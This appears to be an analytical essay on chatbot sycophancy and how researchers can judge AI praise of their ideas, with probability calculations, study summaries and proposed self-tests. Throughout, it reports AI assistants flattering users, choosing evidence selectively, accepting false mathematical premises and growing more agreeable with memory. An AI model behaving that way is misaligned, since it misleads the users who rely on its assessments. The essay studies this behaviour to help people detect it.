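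When users know about sycophancy, a sycophantic chatbot that reports only the truth causes more spirals than one that can make things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the truthful chatbot's bias is harder to detect. Suppose a user wrongly says that her idea works. In their settings, an impartial chatbot reports supporting evidence 40% of the time. A fully sycophantic chatbot that can invent evidence reports support every time, so she soon notices the bias. One that reports only the truth can support her whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence does, which is 64% of the time. She needs many more replies to distinguish 64% from 40% than 100% from 40%.

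Knowing that a chatbot selects its evidence also helps her interpret it. If she knew that it always chose the more flattering of two true facts, its support for her idea should multiply the odds that the idea works by about 1.3 instead of 1.5. An objection should multiply the odds against it by 2.25 instead of 1.5, because the chatbot objects only when both facts count against her idea. Puppart and Aru's students became more suspicious of everything, without distinguishing between support and objections in this way. The frequent AI users in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment may have partly learned to make this distinction.

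Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that π was between 50% and 70% in leading models in 2025. Any reduction in π helps naive users. But informed users are at less risk of false certainty from a chatbot that flatters them constantly than from one that does so occasionally, at least if it invents evidence. A developer who reduced π from 70% to 40% might therefore make false certainty slightly more common among informed users. These users would still benefit overall, because they learn almost nothing from a very sycophantic chatbot and remain as undecided as they were at the start.

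The model doesn't show that real people are naive in this way. The naive user could be someone who believes that machines are neutral, or someone who has never thought about where a chatbot's evidence comes from. Neither simulated user wants her idea to work, so the model leaves out vanity. The informed user knows things she couldn't learn from a banner, including how often each kind of evidence would turn up if the idea did or didn't work. The difference between the two users measures how much assuming impartiality could matter. The small effects of the banners suggest that people who read a warning stay much closer to the naive user than to the informed one.

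A real user can learn part of what the informed user knows by copying the Reddit user with the start-up. Suppose a researcher submits twenty ideas that she knows are bad, and the chatbot praises seventeen of them. If one in five of her own ideas is good, the chatbot's praise can raise her estimate that a new idea is good from 20% to only 23%, even if it praises every good idea. The test works only if she presents the bad ideas as she would present her own. Parikh found that models agree more after a user announces a decision, so a chatbot may praise an idea she is excited about more readily than the ones she planted.

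## Whether the findings apply to researchers judging their own ideas

The chatbot that called the researcher's idea original seemed more neutral than the friend who called it brilliant, but the two differed in other ways too. Any of those differences could also explain why she believed the chatbot.

| | The friend | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to be kind | Obvious, because he likes her | Hidden in training that she never saw |
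| Past behaviour | She has heard him praise and criticise many people's ideas | She has seen only its replies to her |
| Content of the praise | A single word | Several paragraphs of fluent technical reasons |
| Knowledge | Probably limited to his own field | Covers most fields, including hers |
| Cost of asking | Some of his time, and embarrassment if the idea is bad | Almost none |

Over the years, the researcher has learned how her friend talks. If he calls most things brilliant but asks about the sample size when he is worried, she can tell a lot from whether he asks. She has also heard what he thinks of colleagues' ideas when he isn't talking to them. She can't see the chatbot's conversations with other users, so she doesn't find out that it calls their ideas original too.

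The technical reasons may matter more than who gives them. In the experiments on political and legal arguments, the label "AI" made little difference once people had reasons to assess. The researcher's friend might also have convinced her if he had written three paragraphs about her method.

A researcher probably shows a chatbot worse ideas than she shows a friend, because asking the chatbot takes almost no effort. Suppose a third of the ideas she takes to her friend are good, but only a tenth of those she shows the chatbot are, and both praise good ideas 1.2 times as often as bad ones. An idea her friend has praised then has a 38% chance of being good, while one the chatbot has praised has a 12% chance. She should therefore trust the chatbot's praise less, even if it praises bad ideas no more readily than her friend does.

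The chatbot also answered second. By the evening she had already heard one favourable opinion, and the chatbot's may have convinced her simply because it agreed.

### Trust in neutrality and trust in competence

*AI Sycophancy*, an article by LaMontagne from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, cites a study by the software company SAP in which 74% of senior executives placed more confidence in AI for advice than in family and friends. The executives may think that AI is more impartial, or just that it knows more about business.

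Experimenters could separate these two kinds of trust by looking at reactions to criticism. A friend's criticism is unusually credible because he had a reason to keep quiet. If the researcher trusts the chatbot mainly because it seems neutral, she should believe its praise more than her friend's, but its criticism less. If she trusts it mainly because it seems better informed than he is, she should believe it more in both cases.

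AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics in 2026, so a researcher can reasonably expect a leading model to follow her argument and know the related literature. But competence alone doesn't make the model's praise diagnostic, meaning much more likely when an idea is good than when it is bad. The model also has to withhold praise from ideas it recognises as bad, and competence doesn't help with that.

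Suppose one in five of the researcher's ideas is good, and the assistant praises whatever she submits in some share of conversations and gives its real assessment in the rest. In its real assessments, an assistant with fairly good judgment praises 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones, and one with excellent judgment praises 95% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. The table shows the chance that a praised idea is good.

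| How often the assistant flatters | Fairly good judge | Excellent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 83% |
| In half of conversations | 27% | 32% |
| In four out of five conversations | 22% | 23% |

Without flattery, the excellent judge's praise is far more informative, but if the assistant flatters half the time, the extra competence adds less than five percentage points to the researcher's estimate. At that rate of flattery, even an assistant that never misjudged an idea would raise her estimate only to 33%.

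This assistant never objects when it is flattering, so its objections are exactly as informative as those of an assistant that never flatters. An objection from the fairly good judge lowers the chance that her idea is good from 20% to 6%, and one from the excellent judge lowers it to about 1%. Greater competence therefore makes a sycophantic assistant's criticism much more informative, while its praise improves only a little.

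There is some evidence that strong models can still be too agreeable about mathematics. *It agrees because you pushed back* cites BrokenMath, a 2025 test of ten models by Petrov and colleagues, in which GPT-5, the strongest of the ten, tried to prove false statements in 29% of cases. GPT-5 is now an old model, and its successors may do better, but its mathematical ability evidently did not stop it from going along with false premises.

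### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned researchers to receive praise for their own ideas from either an AI or a person. The evidence about researchers is therefore indirect.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave working researchers AI-generated comments on their own work. They randomly selected half of 31,020 preprints from the first half of 2024 and emailed their authors a link to the comments. The other authors received nothing. Within a month, the first group had posted 12.55% more revised versions than the second. Few authors revise a preprint in any given month, so this was only about one extra revision for every 200 papers.

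The increase was statistically significant among early-career authors but not among more experienced ones. People with fewer colleagues to ask may pay more attention to a machine, although a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. The experiment also tested critical comments, not praise, and compared them with no comments rather than with comments from a person. A revision doesn't show whether the author thought better or worse of the paper.

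Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, compared AI and human partners as collaborators. Thirty-five student teams wrote one-page research proposals, some with AI and some without. Human reviewers gave both kinds of proposal nearly the same overall scores. GPT-4.1 also scored the proposals and gave the AI-assisted ones higher scores, especially for broad applicability.

If GPT-4.1 favours work that AI helped to produce, a researcher who develops an idea with one chatbot and takes it to another may get inflated praise for a reason other than sycophancy. However, the two kinds of team addressed the same research question in only one of twenty cases, so GPT-4.1 may have favoured some of the questions.

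After working with AI, the students rated it as more helpful than they had expected, but it had sped up their work less than they had expected, and they were slightly less confident about using it in research. Only 19 of the survey participants were in this group, and the surveys covered their views of AI, not how good they thought their own proposals were.

An experiment under way at MIT should show more about the effects of different kinds of sycophancy. LaMontagne reports that the researchers vary "numerical" sycophancy, in which the answer moves towards what the user believes, and "verbal" sycophancy, meaning flattery and reassurance. They also study how far users recognise each kind. The experiment concerns economic decisions, though, not research ideas.

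A direct test would collect ideas from working researchers, give each researcher a favourable or critical assessment attributed to an AI, a friend or a stranger, and measure their confidence in the idea before and after. The critical assessments would help to show whether researchers trust a source because they think it is neutral or because they think it is competent. The experimenters would have to explain the experiment to participants at the end, because otherwise some might spend months on an idea that was praised at random.

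### What researchers think of AI reviews

Researchers have given their opinions of AI feedback on a large scale. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI had an AI system review all 22,977 papers that reached full review, alongside at least two human reviewers per paper. Everyone could see which review came from the AI. That review contained no score or recommendation to accept or reject.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of authors and committee members with 5,834 responses, each about one review. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews led most on identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (by 0.61). But respondents also thought the AI reviews put more emphasis on minor issues, contained more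 technical errors and gave slightly more unhelpful suggestions. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

Answering the survey was optional, and the 575 author responses about AI reviews cover at most 2.5% of those reviews. People with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer. Authors may have resented the AI less because it gave no score that could count against them. The AI and the human reviewers wrote different reviews, so the effect of the label can't be separated from the effect of the content. Each AI review listed a paper's strengths, but most of the survey questions were about how well the reviews found problems and suggested improvements.

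The written comments are more directly relevant to the three-step claim. One of the most frequent compliments was that the AI reviews were more objective and consistent than human ones, so some researchers see machines as neutral. The most frequent complaint was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly, and a chatbot makes the same kind of judgment when it calls an idea original and important.

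Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on published papers into which a language model had inserted flaws. The full system found 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. With a single prompt, which is closer to how most people use a chatbot, the figures were 61% and 26%. So if a chatbot doesn't object to the importance of an idea, that is only weak evidence that the idea is important.

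The AI reviews seem to have influenced committee members less than their ratings might suggest. Only 13.8% said an AI review had changed how they evaluated or interpreted the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. These answers are self-reported, and the experiments on labels showed that people's opinions of an adviser are a poor guide to its influence.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, examined whether trust in AI criticism is justified. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best human.

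The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human did, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. The comparison may favour the AI reviewers, because they could raise at most five points per paper and so probably left out their weakest ones, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine.

These results give a researcher good reason to listen to AI criticism, but not to believe AI praise, which the scientists did not rate. The scientists found that AI reviewers were repeatedly too harsh about minor issues. A model that is overcritical as a reviewer may still flatter the same paper's author in a chat, so its harshness in reviews is no evidence that it is neutral in chats.

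Kim and colleagues also found that criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped much more (21%) than those from two human reviewers (3%). If praise overlaps in the same way, a researcher who takes her idea to three chatbots gets much less than three independent opinions.

### What heavy users report

Someone who develops an idea with the same assistant for months is in a different position from an author who reads one review. In September 2026, Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou, who both work in scholarly publishing, wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen that as an assistant learns a researcher's habits, it becomes more useful but also more accepting of her assumptions, until it is a sophisticated "yes" man. It may then select evidence and counterarguments to fit the way she already thinks.

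Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* attributes the growing agreeableness to details a chatbot stores about the user and the conversation. Staiman and Zhou cite an experiment that used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Models often agreed more when they had information about the user. A condensed user profile produced the largest increase in agreement in three of the five models, and one model showed no significant change.

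This makes it harder for a researcher to learn from experience. If the assistant has become more agreeable as it learned about her, the praise it gave her in the first month is a poor guide to what its praise means now. So she might be wrong to think that a year of conversations has taught her how far to trust it, as years of lunches have with her friend.

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a September 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that more and more people wrongly believed they had made an important scientific discovery with a language model's help. It advises anyone who thinks they have made such a discovery to check it even if they feel confident, because far more people have fooled themselves than have made real breakthroughs.

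The post predates the AI discoveries of 2026, and real breakthroughs made with AI are more common now. The advice still applies, because a chatbot may congratulate people who are wrong as warmly as those who are right.

Such accounts come from people who have noticed a problem, in themselves or in others. The accounts can't show how many researchers have been misled by a chatbot, or whether those researchers trusted the chatbot's neutrality, respected its knowledge or just enjoyed the praise.

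### Asking without giving away the answer

General warnings about sycophancy had little detectable effect in the banner experiment, so a researcher may learn more by testing her own AI assistant. The easiest precaution is to ask it a question instead of stating a conviction.

In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) turned each of 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, into ten statements. The statements varied in certainty, in who held the opinion and in whether they affirmed or denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to the questions and statements, and two AI graders scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points.

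Sycophancy also rose with the user's certainty. Most of the increase came when the wording changed from a plain statement to "I believe", and "I am convinced" added little more. The researchers then tried several ways to reduce sycophancy. The numbers in the table are on the scale of their statistical model, and lower numbers mean less sycophancy.

| What happened to the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
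|---|---|
| The model answered it as it was | 1.13 |
| The model had instructions not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model turned it into a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| A separate model turned it into a question first | −0.55 |

Part of the difference in sycophancy between questions and statements comes from how Dubois and colleagues measured it. The graders looked for excessive agreement and for replies that matched the user's preference, and a plain question contains no opinion to agree with. Asking should help for the same reason, since a model can't adapt its answer to a preference it can't detect. The questions were about hobbies, relationships and health, so the size of the benefit for research ideas is unknown. The experiment also covered only single replies, not longer conversations, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* points out.

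A question can reveal the answer a researcher wants, as "Is my idea promising?" does. Staiman and Zhou recommend that researchers first ask the model without giving their own view, then reveal it and ask whether the analysis changes. If the verdict becomes more favorable but the evidence is the same, they have seen how much their preference affects it.

The wording of a question can also change the answer considerably, even when it reveals no preference. Parikh found that the 106 models said yes 48% of the time to questions like "Is Luna the better choice?" and 71% of the time to "Should I go with Luna?" When the prompt also named the alternative, they said yes to the first question only 31% of the time. Parikh asked about both options in every pair, so models that said yes 71% of the time must often have approved both. "Should I pursue this idea?" is probably a poor question for the same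 reason.

Sounding unsure may not help either. With the first of these wordings, 103 of the 106 models agreed more with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than with the same sentence ending in "right?", by 27 percentage points on average. Dubois and colleagues found the opposite pattern for certainty, but they scored longer replies to statements, while Parikh counted one-word answers about personal decisions. Leaving out the opinion seems safer than softening it.

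A researcher could also ask the assistant to rank her idea against several others, since it can't put all of them first. But its ranking may be poor. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave scores fairly close to those of human reviewers but often disagreed with them about which proposal was better.

### Presenting the idea as someone else's

If an assistant favours its user, it should be less generous to an idea it attributes to a stranger. The evidence for this is modest. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" lowered Dubois and colleagues' sycophancy estimate only from 1.42 to 1.19, while an instruction not to be sycophantic lowered it to 0.73. However, "the user" is still the person the assistant is helping, so attributing the belief to a third party might have a larger effect.

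*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 21 ways of presenting an opinion about factual questions. Models gave in most to opinions presented as shared with the user ("we think") and least to those attributed to another AI. A researcher might therefore get a more independent judgment of her idea by saying that another AI proposed it, though findings about agreement on factual questions may not apply to praise for ideas.

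A stronger version uses two new conversations with the assistant's memory turned off. In both, the researcher says she is reviewing the proposal for a funder, but in one she is inclined to accept it and in the other to reject it. If the assistant supports her both times, its answers give her no information about the idea, just as a chatbot's answers don't show who was right in a quarrel if it clears both sides.

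This test only detects favouritism, so an assistant that praises strangers' bad ideas as warmly as the researcher's own would pass it. To detect general leniency, she has to submit ideas that she knows are bad.

### A check with twenty ideas

The best ideas for testing this are ones that somebody has already tried. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) reports how reviewers scored the results of 43 ideas that researchers had carried out, which is a firmer basis for judging an idea than a first impression. On a smaller scale, a researcher could search her old notebooks for ten unpublished ideas that worked and ten that failed. If the ideas were published, the assistant may know how they turned out. She first decides what will count as praise, such as a recommendation to pursue the idea. She then describes all twenty with the enthusiasm she would show for a new idea, and submits each in a separate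 conversation without memory.

If the assistant praises nine of the ten good ideas and seven of the ten bad ones, it is about 1.29 times (0.9/0.7) as likely to praise a good idea as a bad one. If one in five of her new ideas is good, praise raises the odds that an idea is good from 0.25 to about 0.32, which raises the probability from 20% to about 24%.

| | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
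| Share of good ideas it praises | 90% | 56% to nearly 100% |
| Share of bad ideas it praises | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| Likelihood ratio of its praise | 1.29 | 0.8 to 2.0 |
| Chance that a praised new idea is good | 24% | 17% to 34% |

The last interval includes 20%, so she can't be sure the praise carries any information. If praise had nothing to do with quality and the assistant praised sixteen of the twenty ideas, the two groups would still differ by at least two praised ideas 58% of the time. With 100 good and 100 bad ideas and the same rates of praise, the interval would shrink to 22–27%, but few people have that many finished projects.

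Asking about each idea five times would produce 100 replies, but still only twenty ideas. This distinction can change a study's results. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, human ideas scored significantly higher overall than AI-generated ones when the researchers counted each of 181 reviews separately, but none of the differences was significant when they averaged the reviews of each of the 43 ideas.

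If she has few past successes, she can test the assistant with bad ideas alone. In the earlier example, it praised seventeen of twenty bad ideas, so the 95% interval for its true rate is 62% to 97%. Even if the rate is 62% and it praises every good idea, its praise can raise her estimate that an idea is good from 20% to at most 29%. The test gives her an upper limit on how much the praise should raise her estimate, but it can't show that the praise is informative.

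A researcher might learn more from an assistant that praises everything if she also asks it to score each idea out of ten. If it gives the good ideas 9 and most of the bad ones 7, the scores can help her tell them apart.

Ten good and ten bad ideas are enough to rule out the judge she originally imagined, though not to show precisely how well the praise separates good ideas from bad. A neutral judge that praised only 20% of bad ideas would praise seven or more out of ten less than once in a thousand tests. The seven bad ideas that were praised are also worth resubmitting as a stranger's. If the assistant now criticises most of them, it was favouring her, and she can get better assessments by hiding which ideas are hers. If it praises them again, it is probably lenient with everyone or unable to recognise a bad idea, and hiding her name won't help.
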